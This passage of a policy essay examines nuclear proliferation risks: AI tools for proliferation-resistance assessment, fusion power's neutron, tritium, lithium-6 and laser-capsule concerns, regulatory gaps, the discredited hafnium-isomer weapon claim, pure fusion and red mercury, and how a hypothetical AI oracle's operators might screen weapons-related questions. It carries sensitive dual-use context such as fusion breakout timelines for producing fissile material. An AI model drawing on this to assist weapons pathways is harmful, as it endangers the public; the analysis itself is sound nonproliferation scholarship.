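By 2026, interest in using AI for this work was growing. The National Academies webinar *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, scheduled for October 2026, was to cover whether AI could analyse proliferation risks, inform safeguards and evaluate design choices before a plant is built. The announcement mentions digital twins, computer models that mirror a particular facility. A companion session in September, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Across the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, was to cover AI in fuel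 production and waste management as well. Both announcements describe possible uses and give no results.

AI could most easily supply the checks that the 2013 committee found missing. A program could recalculate a ranking under thousands of different weights and count how often the ranking reversed. AI could also compare each expert's reasoning with the design documents. It would be less useful for replacing the experts, because a model trained on their published work would tend to repeat their opinions, possibly with more confidence.

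*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assesses AI itself by sorting technologies into those that enable proliferation and those that improve detection, then simulating how the balance between them might shift. Its scenarios range from "Limited AI", in which the enabling technologies level off, to "Transformative AI", in which they grow almost exponentially and remove key constraints on proliferation. If the enabling technologies advance steadily while detection improves only in occasional steps, uncertainty about who could build a weapon undetected grows. This result depends on assumed growth rates that nobody has measured, so the paper is more useful as an argument for monitoring both kinds of technology than as a forecast.

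An AI tool that could carry out a full assessment would create an information hazard, because a detailed pathway analysis ranks a plant's weak points by how easy they are to exploit. The forum tells analysts to use broad categories where they can, and to leave anything more specific to organisations that can protect secrets. A tool that assessed a design for a reactor company would need the same restriction, perhaps returning only its recommended changes.

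### Scoring an answer instead of a plant

An oracle's operators might want to rate its answers in the same way before releasing them. Reviewers could easily adapt the first step, which is to define several actors, such as a state with a civilian nuclear industry, a state without one and a small group. For each actor, they could then estimate how much an answer would reduce the technical difficulty, cost and time of a weapons effort, compared with what that actor could already find or work out. The comparison is necessary because most pathways to a weapon exist whether or not the oracle answers.

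Other parts of the method are hard to apply to an answer. An answer contains no material to classify, and there is no site for inspectors to visit, so detection resource efficiency has no meaning. Detection probability would have to refer to what people might later build. For a new enrichment method, the most important question could be whether a plant based on the answer would be harder to find.

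The absence of inspection matters more than the loss of one measure. A government may accept a reprocessing plant with poor ratings if inspectors are there continuously. Under INPRO's basic principle, neither a plant's own features nor its outside controls are sufficient alone. An answer's proliferation resistance depends only on its content and any limits the operator sets on who may ask. A plant also has one host state, whose treaty record reviewers can examine under INPRO, while an answer might reach any state. Reviewers would therefore have to rate the answer for the actor it would help most.

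Timing is another difference. The 2013 committee wanted assessments repeated as a technology develops, because early ones go out of date. Reassessing a reactor design can improve it, but an operator that reconsiders a published answer cannot withdraw it.

Reviewers could still settle many cases without weighting the measures. A new enrichment method, for example, would probably rate worse than a reactor safety analysis on difficulty, cost and time. Harder cases would include a recycling process that is easier to inspect but also much cheaper to build. Written answers to a few fixed questions, like those that export reviewers use, would show that conflict to whoever had to decide, while a combined score would hide it.

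The forum's practice of linking steps into pathways may be the most useful part to borrow. An answer that fills one gap may do little harm at first, but much more once the same user has filled the others. An operator would therefore have to record each user's questions and assess them together, which takes more effort and intrudes more on ordinary users than checking each answer separately.

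## Fusion power: neutrons, tritium and laser-driven capsules

Fission reactors run on uranium or plutonium, so inspectors always have nuclear material to count. A fusion power plant would run on forms of hydrogen and would normally contain almost no fissile material. That removes the largest weapons risk of a nuclear power station, but it leaves the plant outside most of the inspection system, which exists to track such material. Some risk remains because neutrons from the plant could convert uranium or thorium into fissile material, its tritium fuel is also used in warheads, and research on laser-driven fuel capsules shares physics with thermonuclear weapons.

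No fusion plant supplies electricity yet, so governments still have time to write rules before an industry develops, but investors are moving quickly. A 2024 industry survey cited in *Panel on Nonproliferation and Safeguards Aspects of Fusion* (Glaser, 2025) counted at least 45 companies with more than $7 billion in funding.

### How a fusion plant works

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei, whereas fission splits heavy ones. Most fusion companies plan to use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because they fuse more easily than other fuels. Even so, the fuel in a magnetic fusion machine must reach about 100 million degrees Celsius, according to Lashanlo's *Nuclear Fusion and its National Security Considerations* (2026), a primer from Livermore. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus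 and a fast neutron.

No solid container could hold such a plasma. Magnetic fusion machines hold it with magnetic fields for seconds or longer, usually in a ring-shaped chamber called a tokamak. Laser fusion machines compress a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that it burns within billionths of a second, before it can fly apart. In both kinds of plant, escaping neutrons would heat a surrounding layer called the blanket, and the plant would turn that heat into electricity. The blanket would also contain lithium, which turns into fresh tritium when neutrons strike it.

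None of this requires uranium or plutonium. Some blanket materials naturally contain traces of uranium, which would slowly turn into small amounts of plutonium. Ball, Peterson and colleagues do not consider this urgent but recommend stricter purity limits in *Assessing the Risk of Proliferation via Fissile Material Breeding* (2024). Fusion-fission hybrids, by contrast, would deliberately combine a fusion machine with uranium or thorium, and existing safeguards would apply to them. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Inertial Confinement Fusion Targets* (2013) concluded that a hybrid would have the proliferation disadvantages and economic problems of both technologies.

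### Neutrons

Ordinary reactors make plutonium when neutrons strike uranium-238. A fusion plant would also produce many neutrons, so a state could make plutonium there by adding uranium. In *Proliferation risks of magnetic fusion energy*, Glaser and Goldston (2012) considered three ways a state might do this: building a secret fusion machine, secretly misusing a declared plant, or openly breaking out of its non-proliferation commitments.

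*Fusion present low proliferation risk, experts conclude* (IOP Publishing, 2012) reports that experts thought a small secret fusion machine highly implausible. It would need at least 40 megawatts of power around the clock, while a secret centrifuge plant could run on less than half a megawatt, as many ordinary industrial sites do. A state that wanted to hide its work would therefore have little reason to choose fusion.

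A declared fusion power plant could in principle produce a lot of fissile material, but Glaser and Goldston expected inspectors to catch secret misuse easily. The plant should contain no more than a trace of uranium, so inspectors would only have to detect any excess, rather than show that nothing is missing from a large stock of nuclear material, as they must at a fission plant.

Glaser and Goldston estimated that, in a breakout, a fusion plant would take one to two months to yield any weapons-usable material. A state that breaks out from a fission programme may already have plutonium in its spent fuel. Glaser and Goldston added that other governments could use the delay to shut down the fusion plant's power supply or cooling towers without spreading radioactive contamination.

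Glaser and Goldston concluded that the risks from fusion are low compared with fission, assuming that IAEA safeguards apply to both. But no current rule provides for routine inspections of fusion plants. In *Safeguard Requirements for Fusion Power Plants*, Goldston and Glaser state that fusion needs safeguards if it is to be highly attractive from a non-proliferation point of view.

Ball and colleagues, including Scott Kemp, who led the *Science* article on HALEU, studied breakout in more detail. They simulated a plant like ARC, a compact tokamak that originated at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and is being developed by Commonwealth Fusion Systems. In every case with natural lithium in the blanket, the plant made what the IAEA calls a significant quantity of fissile material, roughly enough for a first weapon, in less than six months at full power. They found no side effect, such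 as extra heat or lost tritium production, that would definitely stop the process.

This calculation models a plant that nobody has built. It leaves out some structures that would absorb neutrons and assumes months of uninterrupted full power, which no fusion machine has come close to achieving, so a real plant would probably be slower. The state would also need a reprocessing plant, which the National Research Council panel expected current safeguards to detect.

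Ball and colleagues are more pessimistic than Glaser and Goldston about what other governments could do. They point out that the first United Nations resolution finding Iran in breach came more than four years after the IAEA began its formal investigation in 2002. A breakout that took weeks or months would be over long before such a resolution. They also warn that an attack on an operating fusion plant could release a lot of radioactive material, which leaves mainly political options. Striking only the power supply would reduce that danger, but a government might still hesitate.

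In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, so the claim that safeguards have never detected proliferation is too strong.

Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, propose that inspectors could eventually monitor fusion plants for antineutrinos, particles that fission products emit and that shielding cannot stop. Uranium in a fusion plant would undergo some fission, so a detector could reveal it without exposing the company's designs. Rapid production would give a strong signal, but slower production would be harder to detect, so they suggest combining the detector with other methods.

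### Tritium and lithium-6

Tritium is scarce, and about 5 percent of any stock decays each year. Lashanlo puts the current stockpile at less than 30 kilograms and the price at up to $40,000 a gram. A plant producing one gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms a year, so each plant would have to breed its own. In a fusion industry, many power companies would therefore handle tritium in bulk.

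Tritium alone cannot make a nuclear weapon. The National Research Council panel judged that only a state with relatively advanced capabilities would find it useful. The main risk is vertical proliferation, in which a state improves an arsenal it already has. Even a small diversion could matter to such a state and would be hard to detect. Ball and colleagues expect fusion plants to have little tritium to spare. This would discourage a large diversion, which could leave a plant short of fuel, but not a small one.

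Tritium is also hard to measure because it is a gas that soaks into dust and surfaces. Sauter (2026), in *Fusion Energy in Nuclear Weapons Law*, reports that experts disagree about how much inspectors could miss. One study found a substantial chance that a diversion would go unnoticed for years, while one researcher thinks a control system could detect the loss of a single gram.

IAEA safeguards do not cover tritium. The Nuclear Suppliers Group lists it as a dual-use good, so its members license exports, but no outside body checks the tritium a country breeds and uses at home. The United States has itself weakened the separation between civilian and military tritium. It makes tritium for its warheads in civilian power reactors, as Diesendorf and colleagues (2023) note in *Analyzing the Nuclear Weapons Proliferation Risk Posed by a Mature Fusion Technology*.

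Many blanket designs raise a similar problem because they need lithium enriched in lithium-6, which weapons programmes also use. This isotope makes up less than a tenth of natural lithium. The United States stopped separating it in 1963, after its mercury-based process contaminated the surroundings. Lashanlo reports that only China and Russia still actively produce it, though researchers in Texas and Zürich announced a mercury-free method in 2025.

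Two non-proliferation aims conflict over lithium enrichment. Ball and colleagues found that more lithium-6 in the blanket would substantially slow the production of fissile material, so they suggest enriching the lithium to protect against breakout. But governments control exports of all lithium enriched above its natural level, and *Lithium enrichment threatens to curb fusion deployment* (2026) warns that non-proliferation concerns could limit how far fusion companies may enrich it. Export controls meant to protect against thermonuclear weapons could therefore make it easier for a state to get material for its first bomb. A new nuclear state would probably be the worse outcome, which favours supplying enriched lithium under licence to states without nuclear weapons, although the protection would last only as long as the supplier controlled the lithium.

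### Laser-driven capsules and the National Ignition Facility

The dual-use concern with laser fusion is the knowledge gained from it. The leading machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore, which aims 192 laser beams at a target containing a tiny fuel capsule. In December 2022, an experiment there became the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered, producing 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. By April 2025 the yield had reached 8.6 megajoules. NIF is still far from a power station, because its lasers use more than a hundred times as much electrical energy as they deliver in light.

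NIF supports both energy research and the weapons programme, but the weapons programme has paid for most US research of this kind. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992. Capsule experiments give its scientists information they could otherwise get only from a nuclear test, and help them check the computer codes they use to assess ageing warheads. When the Department of Energy announced the 2022 result, it promised benefits for both the stockpile and clean energy.

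The US government classified all research on laser-driven fusion capsules in 1964. By 1974 it had declassified most of the work on capsules that lasers strike directly, and in 1993 it declassified nearly all information on laboratory experiments. Some target designs and parts of the computer codes are still classified.

The National Research Council panel judged the proliferation risks of laser fusion power to be real but probably controllable. It was more concerned about indirect drive, in which the lasers heat a container around the capsule, than about direct drive, in which they strike the capsule itself, because the physics of indirect drive is closer to that of thermonuclear weapons. NIF's record experiments used indirect drive. An official told the panel that European programmes did not favour indirect drive for energy because of this link to weapons, and that they kept weapons codes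 out of their civilian work.

The panel also considered research sites a greater concern than power plants. Scientists at a research site can vary their experiments and have instruments designed to reveal the physics, while a power plant would repeat one well-understood process. But understanding fusion physics is different from knowing how to design a weapon, and the panel wrote that no fusion facility could adequately replace the experience a country gains from nuclear tests. It also saw no credible near-term prospect of a weapon that used lasers to set off fusion without fissile material.

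These conclusions have held up fairly well, but the panel wrote nine years before NIF's success. Several companies now want to build laser fusion plants. While they are still testing capsules, they are more like research sites than finished plants, and the panel worried more about research sites. The panel also expected open research to spread much of this physics eventually, whatever the United States did. China is reportedly building a laser facility about 50 percent larger than NIF.

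A company could hardly sell power plants abroad if its capsules were classified, and the panel warned that refusing to share technology might push some countries into secret programmes. Sauter thinks a ban on indirect drive in states without nuclear weapons would be disproportionate. He suggests that outside experts review each plant's design, or that suppliers sell finished plants whose settings the buyer cannot change.

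### Where the rules stand

In 2023, the US NRC decided to regulate fusion under its rules for byproduct materials, which already cover radioactive substances in hospitals and industry, instead of its rules for nuclear reactors. Congress wrote that approach into law in 2024. Many states license byproduct materials themselves under agreements with the NRC. Tennessee became the first with its own framework for fusion, according to World Nuclear News' *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations* (2026). In September 2026, it issued a commercial licence to Type One Energy for the Bull Run site, as Nuclear Newswire's *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy* (2026) reports.

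Byproduct rules are a sensible way to protect workers and neighbours from radiation, but Loy argues in *Beyond Byproduct Rethinking Tritium in Fusion Technologies* that they may not adequately address tritium's role in vertical proliferation. He also wants the nuclear-armed states to publish more about their tritium production.

Britain likewise exempts fusion plants from nuclear site licensing and leaves their oversight to its health and safety and environmental regulators. Hammoud and Khan (2026) point out in *A new look at non-proliferation for fusion energy* that no British regulator is responsible for preventing the diversion or misuse of fusion technology, even though the government has committed more than £2.5 billion to its fusion strategy.

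In 2023, the IAEA took the position that fusion systems are not subject to safeguards because they neither use nor produce fissile material, according to *Is Fusion Energy Proliferation Resistant?* (Chew and Ngo, 2026). The main lists of nuclear exports that require safeguards also explicitly exclude fusion reactors.

Experts disagree about whether inspectors could visit a fusion plant under the Additional Protocol. Ball and colleagues say they could not, because the plant would not routinely process nuclear material. Sauter concludes that inspectors could take samples there to check that no fissile material is present. His reading fits the protocol's purpose better, but even then the protocol would allow only occasional checks, and only in states that have accepted it.

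### Are export controls enough?

In *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants*, Hua, Desai and colleagues (2022) argue that fusion should stay outside the NPT. Two of them worked for Helion Energy, a fusion company, and a third for a law firm's energy practice. They point out that the treaty covers uranium, thorium, plutonium and equipment specially made to process or produce fissile material, and that a normal fusion plant involves none of these. Amending the treaty would require a consensus that governments probably could not reach. They would rely on existing dual-use export controls, adapted to fusion where necessary. Several of them have since written *Building a path toward global deployment of fusion* (Desai, Hua and Roma, 2025), a policy brief on exports.

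Hua and colleagues' strongest technical argument is that a state would have to modify a fusion plant substantially before it could make fissile material. On the risk of breakout, they reply that safeguards are meant to detect violations and were never meant to stop a state that breaks the rules openly. That is correct, but it does not support leaving out inspectors, because an export licence cannot give other governments early warning once the plant is running. A licence also would not cover a plant that a country designed and built itself.

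Export controls also have a gap. Sauter notes that the rules for exporting some fusion-related goods require the buyer to accept IAEA safeguards, but those safeguards mostly do not apply to fusion. Governments would have to amend the export guidelines to make that condition meaningful.

Diesendorf and colleagues are much more worried. They warn that a "mature fusion economy", with plants all over the world, could supply material for large arsenals, spread the relevant skills and become impractical to monitor. Their warning about scale is reasonable, because the IAEA already struggles to inspect the relatively few plants that handle nuclear material in bulk. But their study lists ways things could go wrong without estimating how likely each one is. They also doubt that fusion will ever compete with wind and solar power, in which case this economy may never exist.

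For now, a state that wanted fissile material would probably choose the fission technology that dozens of countries already have. The National Research Council panel made an exception for regions without nuclear facilities, where a fusion plant that inspectors could not visit might increase the risk of proliferation. Southeast Asia, which has no operating nuclear power stations, could eventually face this problem. Singapore has agreed with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to develop technology for a commercial plant. Chew and Ngo consider fusion largely resistant to proliferation, but they urge governments in the region to help shape the rules while other countries are deciding them. They also worry that controls on tritium could hold back fusion there.

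Hammoud and Khan want Britain to set up an expert group before companies settle their designs. They note that a single fusion site would combine a powerful neutron source with tritium, lithium-6 and deuterium, and that no existing framework addresses the combined risk. They think governments can begin without a new treaty. Sauter goes further and proposes a separate fusion treaty, possibly with its own agency. The treaty would offer countries common safety rules and technical help in return for inspection, and could apply equally to nuclear-armed states. That would address vertical proliferation better than the NPT does, but those states have rarely welcomed such inspections.

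A modest first step that is easier to defend would be to extend safeguards by design to fusion, as Glaser recommends. Governments would involve the IAEA early and require companies to leave room for instruments that detect uranium. The 2012 finding of low risk would then apply to real plants.

### What an oracle could contribute

Magnetic fusion still needs better control of the plasma, stronger and cheaper magnets, and walls that can survive years of neutron damage. An oracle could help with all of these at little direct risk. For example, in 2022 researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used a neural network to control the shape of the plasma in a working tokamak, and knowing how to do this does not help anyone obtain fissile material or design a warhead.

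The indirect effect would be larger. If an oracle's answers worked, many countries would acquire strong neutron sources and large amounts of tritium sooner. Inspectors could find and visit such large plants, but only if governments had given them the authority. If the oracle brought fusion forward by ten years, governments would have ten fewer years to agree on that authority.

Questions about the blanket need more care, because detailed advice that helps a company use neutrons efficiently to breed enough tritium might also help a state make plutonium. The oracle could compare designs by how easily inspectors could monitor them, or recommend one that is difficult to modify. A cheap way to separate lithium isotopes would pose much the same dilemma as laser enrichment of uranium, but the stakes would be lower because lithium-6 is militarily useful mainly to states that can already build a fission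 weapon.

An oracle might also make cleaner fuels practical. Chew and Ngo describe a mixture of deuterium and helium-3 whose main reaction produces no neutrons, but it needs a much hotter plasma, and helium-3 is extremely scarce on Earth. Diesendorf and colleagues add that a machine able to burn such fuels could probably also run on deuterium alone, which does produce neutrons. Switching fuels would reduce the need for tritium, but there would still be reason to inspect.

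Capsule physics carries the greatest information hazard in fusion research. Companies want to know which capsule will release the most energy, and weapons scientists study closely related questions. The 2013 panel was reassured by the gap between understanding the physics and designing a weapon, but a superintelligent oracle might close much of that gap. The oracle would not supply fissile material or test results, so its answers would help an established weapons state more than a newcomer.

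Laser fusion companies also have many safer questions, such as how to build more efficient lasers that can fire several times a second, optics that withstand the light, and chambers that survive the neutrons. A user told only whether each proposed capsule would ignite could still work out what makes a design succeed by submitting enough of them. Governments already keep the most sensitive capsule calculations inside laboratories with cleared staff, and an oracle's work on them should stay there too.

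## Claimed routes to a nuclear explosion without fissile material: the hafnium affair

Nuclear controls are mostly based on the assumption that a bomb needs uranium or plutonium. If someone found a way to cause a nuclear explosion without either, inspectors, guards and export officials would mostly be watching the wrong things. Several people have claimed or feared such a discovery. The US government spent years and millions of dollars on one such case, which involved a form of the metal hafnium.

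### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a metal object and some glass. In reality, an explosive chain reaction needs material that is very hard to produce. The scenario starts from a real event in September 1933, when Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". The remark annoyed him, and on a walk afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

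Szilard could hardly have kept that secret. Few colleagues would have agreed to stop publishing without a reason, and giving them one would have spread the idea. If a government had banned physics, thousands of dismissed physicists would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating every battery and pane of glass would have been no easier. Even in the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people destroy many cities and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

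The story illustrates Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

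Bostrom uses the thought experiment to argue that people were lucky that nuclear explosions are hard to produce. Physicists in the 1930s did not know this in advance and would have carried on with their research either way. The thought experiment gives no evidence that an easy route exists, and Bostrom doesn't claim it does.

### The hafnium claim

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus in a long-lived excited state. One isomer of hafnium-178 stores more energy per gram than chemical explosives but less than fissile material. It normally releases this energy as gamma rays, with a half-life of 31 years. In January 1999 Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas and his colleagues reported that they had used X-rays to make it decay faster.

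Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004) describes how the group aimed a dental X-ray machine at a tiny sample and counted gamma rays at energies typical of the isomer's decay. At two of these energies the count rose by a few percent, less than three standard deviations above the background. Particle physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery. If the effect was real, though, a weak X-ray could release many times its own energy, and new power sources and weapons looked possible.

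Within weeks the journal received three comments pointing out that the result required the nuclei to absorb X-rays about a million times more readily than nuclear theory allowed. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist soon to become a US arms control official, thought the data looked mostly like noise. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, he recalls that almost as many of the measured gamma-ray lines had weakened under the X-rays as had strengthened.

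Parts of the US defence establishment were more enthusiastic. An intelligence official told Zimmerman that Russia had shown interest in isomers and was probably far ahead. The evidence was a large, expensive Russian site whose purpose nobody in Washington knew. Pentagon estimates apparently included a two-kiloton hand grenade, although nobody explained how a soldier could hold something so radioactive or throw it far enough to survive the explosion.

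### Two failed replications

Zimmerman asked JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government, to review the claim. The panel found the experiment "inconclusive, at best" and suggested a decisive test at a synchrotron, a machine that produces very intense X-rays.

John Becker of Livermore led the test, with colleagues from Argonne and Los Alamos. Hazi (2006) explains the design in *Testing the Physics of Nuclear Isomers*. Argonne's synchrotron produced X-rays about 100,000 times more intense than the dental machine's. Collins's papers had not given the exact X-ray energy that triggered the decay, so the team used a broad beam covering all the energies at which he had reported an effect. A real effect should have been impossible to miss, but the team saw none. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced the result that August in *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated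 Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001).

Collins objected that aluminium in the target had blocked the relevant low-energy X-rays. This was a fair criticism of the design, and in 2002 the team repeated the experiment with a target that let those X-rays through, but again found no effect. According to Argonne National Laboratory, the two experiments showed that any effect must be at least 10,000 times smaller than the one Collins had published. He replied that the new target contained too little of the isomer.

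By then Collins's group was working at a synchrotron in Japan, where it reported a stronger signal at one energy. The group proposed that the atom's electrons were passing energy to the nucleus. Evgenii Tkalya, a theorist in Moscow, calculated that this mechanism was many orders of magnitude too weak. James Carroll, a former collaborator of Collins, ran his own experiments with new colleagues and got only null results.

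### Why most physicists rejected it

The failed replications were physicists' main objection, but they had others that would have applied even if Collins had been right. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist, calculated the energy balance from Collins's own figures. Only about one X-ray interaction in 600 was supposed to trigger a decay, so users would have to put 16 units of energy into X-rays to get 2.45 units back. An explosion would need a chain reaction in which each decay set off at least one more, and Herrmannsfeldt calculated that this was impossible because the gamma rays would lose too much energy in other ways. JASON had also said that even with a chain reaction, the material would fly apart before much of it could react.

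Hafnium would not have removed the material barrier either. The isomer does not occur in nature, and making more than traces would have required enormously expensive new facilities. Producers would then have had to separate it from ordinary hafnium-178. The two differ in mass by only about 1/1,200 as much as uranium-235 and uranium-238, which are already slow and difficult to separate. At best, a rich state would have replaced one scarce material with a scarcer one, whereas Bostrom's scenario requires only common items such as a battery and glass.

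*An Assessment of Nuclear Isomers as an Energy Storage Medium* (Hartouni 2008), a later Livermore study, concluded that practical power systems based on isomers were highly improbable. It attributed the obstacles to the general physics of isomers, which engineers cannot change.

Physicists still study ways to release an isomer's energy. In 2018 a group reported doing so with molybdenum, using a process in which a free electron drops into one of the atom's electron shells and the energy released excites the nucleus. According to *Advances in laser-assisted nuclear decay and nuclear excitation* (2026), the reported rate was about a billion times higher than theory predicted, and a later experiment indicated that ordinary collisions between nuclei had released most of the energy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron scattering*, compared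 three isomers using another process and found hafnium the least responsive, by a factor of at least a thousand. Hafnium has also found a modest use in basic science, with Alves, Elliott and colleagues (2023), in *Dark Matter Constraints from Isomeric 178mHf*, searching for signs of dark matter in the radiation from a sample at Los Alamos.

### A programme that outlived the evidence

Zimmerman had asked JASON whether the proposed mechanism fitted known physics, whether Collins had demonstrated the effect, and whether anyone was likely to make useful quantities of the isomer and release its energy all at once within 20 years. JASON answered no to all three questions, and Zimmerman expected that to end the matter.

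Instead, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research, started two programmes, one on triggering the isomer and the other on mass-producing it. In September 2002 a second review, by the Institute for Defense Analyses, concluded that Collins's 1999 paper "was flawed and should not have passed peer review". DARPA convened its production panel a few months later. Herrmannsfeldt, a member of the panel, asked the chairman to invite someone from the Argonne team to its first meeting, but the chairman refused, saying it would be too disruptive.

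DARPA had budgeted $30 million over two years and cut that roughly in half in early 2004. After a newspaper magazine put the story on its cover, Congress barred the Defense Department from spending money on isomers. The Department of Energy then supported one more experiment. Zimmerman suggested controls to keep the experimenters from tuning their instruments towards a positive result, but the organisers rejected those controls. In 2007 he wrote that nobody had published the experiment's results.

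The journalist Sharon Weinberger wrote a book about the affair. A review of it, *"Imaginary Weapons," Whole Lotta Fun* (2006), quotes DARPA's director, Tony Tether, telling her that "no one remembers the failure", which he meant as a reason to try again. That attitude is defensible in an agency that exists to fund projects that are unlikely to succeed, but it works badly when the agency also avoids the people who have run the decisive test.

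John Gibbons, a former presidential science adviser, concluded in his review of *Imaginary Weapons* that government needs credible independent reviewers, such as the National Academies and the American Physical Society. In this case, however, DARPA already had two sound independent reviews and disregarded both.

The claim also caused trouble for arms control. Supporters argued that an isomer bomb would involve neither fission nor fusion, so the United States could test it despite the test ban treaties. State Department lawyers called this nonsense. Herrmannsfeldt was convinced that the weapon could never work, but he still worried about how countries without nuclear weapons would react to publicity about the Pentagon's plans. A false claim with official backing can also draw people towards weapons research, although it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, which requires true information.

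### Pure fusion and the test ban

Thermonuclear warheads use a fission explosion to start fusion. A pure fusion weapon would need no fission stage and therefore no fissile material. The fusion reaction is well established, unlike the hafnium effect. The dispute in the late 1990s was over whether anyone could start it without fission in a usable weapon, and whether governments should allow research that might show how.

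In April 1997 Hans Bethe, who had led the theory division at Los Alamos during the war, wrote to President Clinton about such weapons. He thought success unlikely, but he asked the government not to fund experiments, computer calculations "or even creative thought" aimed at new kinds of nuclear weapon. He reasoned that American laboratories were the most likely to succeed, and that whatever they invented would eventually spread. Disarmament Diplomacy printed extracts from the letter in *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997).

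Clinton sent the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty to the Senate that September, with an official analysis that said the treaty permitted laser fusion "and similar experiments". According to Jones, Kidder and von Hippel (1998), in *The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT*, officials left "similar" undefined because they could not agree on how far the exemption should go. The three physicists saw no immediate danger that the unclassified research would lead to a militarily attractive weapon, but they wanted limits because some of the experiments seemed to have no realistic civilian use. Jones and von Hippel (1998), in *The question of pure fusion explosions under the CTBT*, proposed banning tritium and capping the number of neutrons in such experiments until governments had openly reviewed the risk.

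The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, an American non-profit, went further in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998). It argued that the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small, a reading that would have made NIF illegal. It accepted that nobody had shown pure fusion weapons to be feasible, but warned that their development would be hard to contain once a laboratory achieved ignition.

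NIF achieved ignition in 2022. No such weapon is publicly known to have followed, but this is only weak evidence against IEER's warning, because a weapons programme would be secret and one of the report's authors had said that nobody could shrink the lasers into a deliverable weapon.

### Red mercury

Red mercury was a fraud from the start. During the 1990s, smugglers and swindlers offered it to buyers at very high prices, supposedly from secret Soviet laboratories. Some described it as an ingredient of ordinary warheads, while others claimed it could set off a fusion bomb without fissile material. Samuel Cohen, the American physicist who invented the neutron bomb, was one of the few specialists who took the stories seriously. When police seized samples, laboratories found ordinary mercury compounds and other cheap materials.

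The red mercury hoax continued despite repeated exposure. In 2006 a London jury acquitted three men accused of trying to buy the substance for terrorists. In 2009 a rumour that old sewing machines contained it drove up their price in Saudi Arabia. Sellers described red mercury as secret, so buyers could treat official denials as confirmation.

### How likely such a route is

Physicists who have examined particular proposals consider a practical route very unlikely, though they seldom estimate the probability. Their main reason is that chemicals, electricity and weak X-rays act on an atom's electrons and barely affect its nucleus. Theory describes this well, and when the hafnium and molybdenum experiments seemed to contradict it by factors of a million or more, later experiments supported the theory. An explosion would also require a chain reaction, which few nuclear processes can sustain.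 And if common materials could explode in some simple arrangement, somebody would probably have caused such an explosion by accident.

New physics occasionally raises the question again. In *Quark-level analogue of nuclear fusion with doubly-heavy baryons*, Karliner and Rosner (2017) predicted that certain particles containing heavy quarks would release energy when they fused. With bottom quarks, each reaction would release about 138 million electronvolts, roughly eight times as much as deuterium-tritium fusion. Karliner told Live Science that he was scared when he first realised this. He and Rosner then worked out that a chain reaction was impossible, because the particles decay almost as soon as they form.

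Rutherford was also confident in 1933, five years before fission was discovered. Physicists now know far more about nuclei than he did, so their confidence deserves more weight, especially about cheap routes that use common materials. It deserves less for pure fusion, where the obstacles are mostly practical. In 2013 the National Research Council's panel on laser fusion ruled out only a "near-term" prospect.

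### Asking an oracle whether a route exists

If a source that officials trusted had told them in 1999 that the hafnium claims were wrong, it could have saved them several years and would have calmed fears about the mysterious Russian site. *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, a Livermore report written during the dispute, acknowledged that an outsider would have difficulty telling which side was right.

Truthfully telling people that a route does not work is usually harmless, but it can redirect their effort. People who spend their money on red mercury are not spending it on stolen uranium, and an honest oracle would end that useful distraction. The explanation can matter more than the answer, because knowing which step fails shows a determined reader what to work on next. An operator could withhold the explanation, but then only people who already trusted the oracle would believe the answer.

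A true answer that a route is open would be much worse, even without details. It would be a pure idea hazard, since Szilard's imaginary colleagues needed only to know that there was something to find. Nobody could take the answer back. If the oracle's operators warned governments so that they could prepare defences, the operators would face Szilard's dilemma, because every official they told could also leak the news.

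The person asking cannot know the answer beforehand. Karliner and Rosner dealt with this by checking privately with colleagues before they published, and Karliner said he would not have published if he had seen any military application. This was sensible for two physicists with one result, but it would fail as a standing policy for an oracle, because anyone who knew the policy could infer from a refusal that the answer was yes.

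Suppose, for illustration, that one proposed route in 1,000 is open. If the operator answers every question whose true answer is no and refuses every question whose true answer is yes, a user who is refused can be certain that the route is open. If the operator also refuses a random half of the questions whose true answer is no, the chance that a refused route is open is only about 1 in 500. Refusing all such questions reveals nothing, but users then lose the harmless answers too.

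The operator therefore has to decide which questions to accept before seeing any answers. It is reasonable to accept a question about a specific public claim, such as whether Collins's experiment showed what he said it did. The idea is already public, the answer is very probably no, and if it were yes, other laboratories would soon find out. An open-ended request to find any way of causing a nuclear explosion without fissile material has none of these advantages. A negative answer would be somewhat reassuring and save a little research money, but a positive one could remove the barrier on which most nuclear controls depend.

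## Nuclear simulation codes and the AI models trained on them

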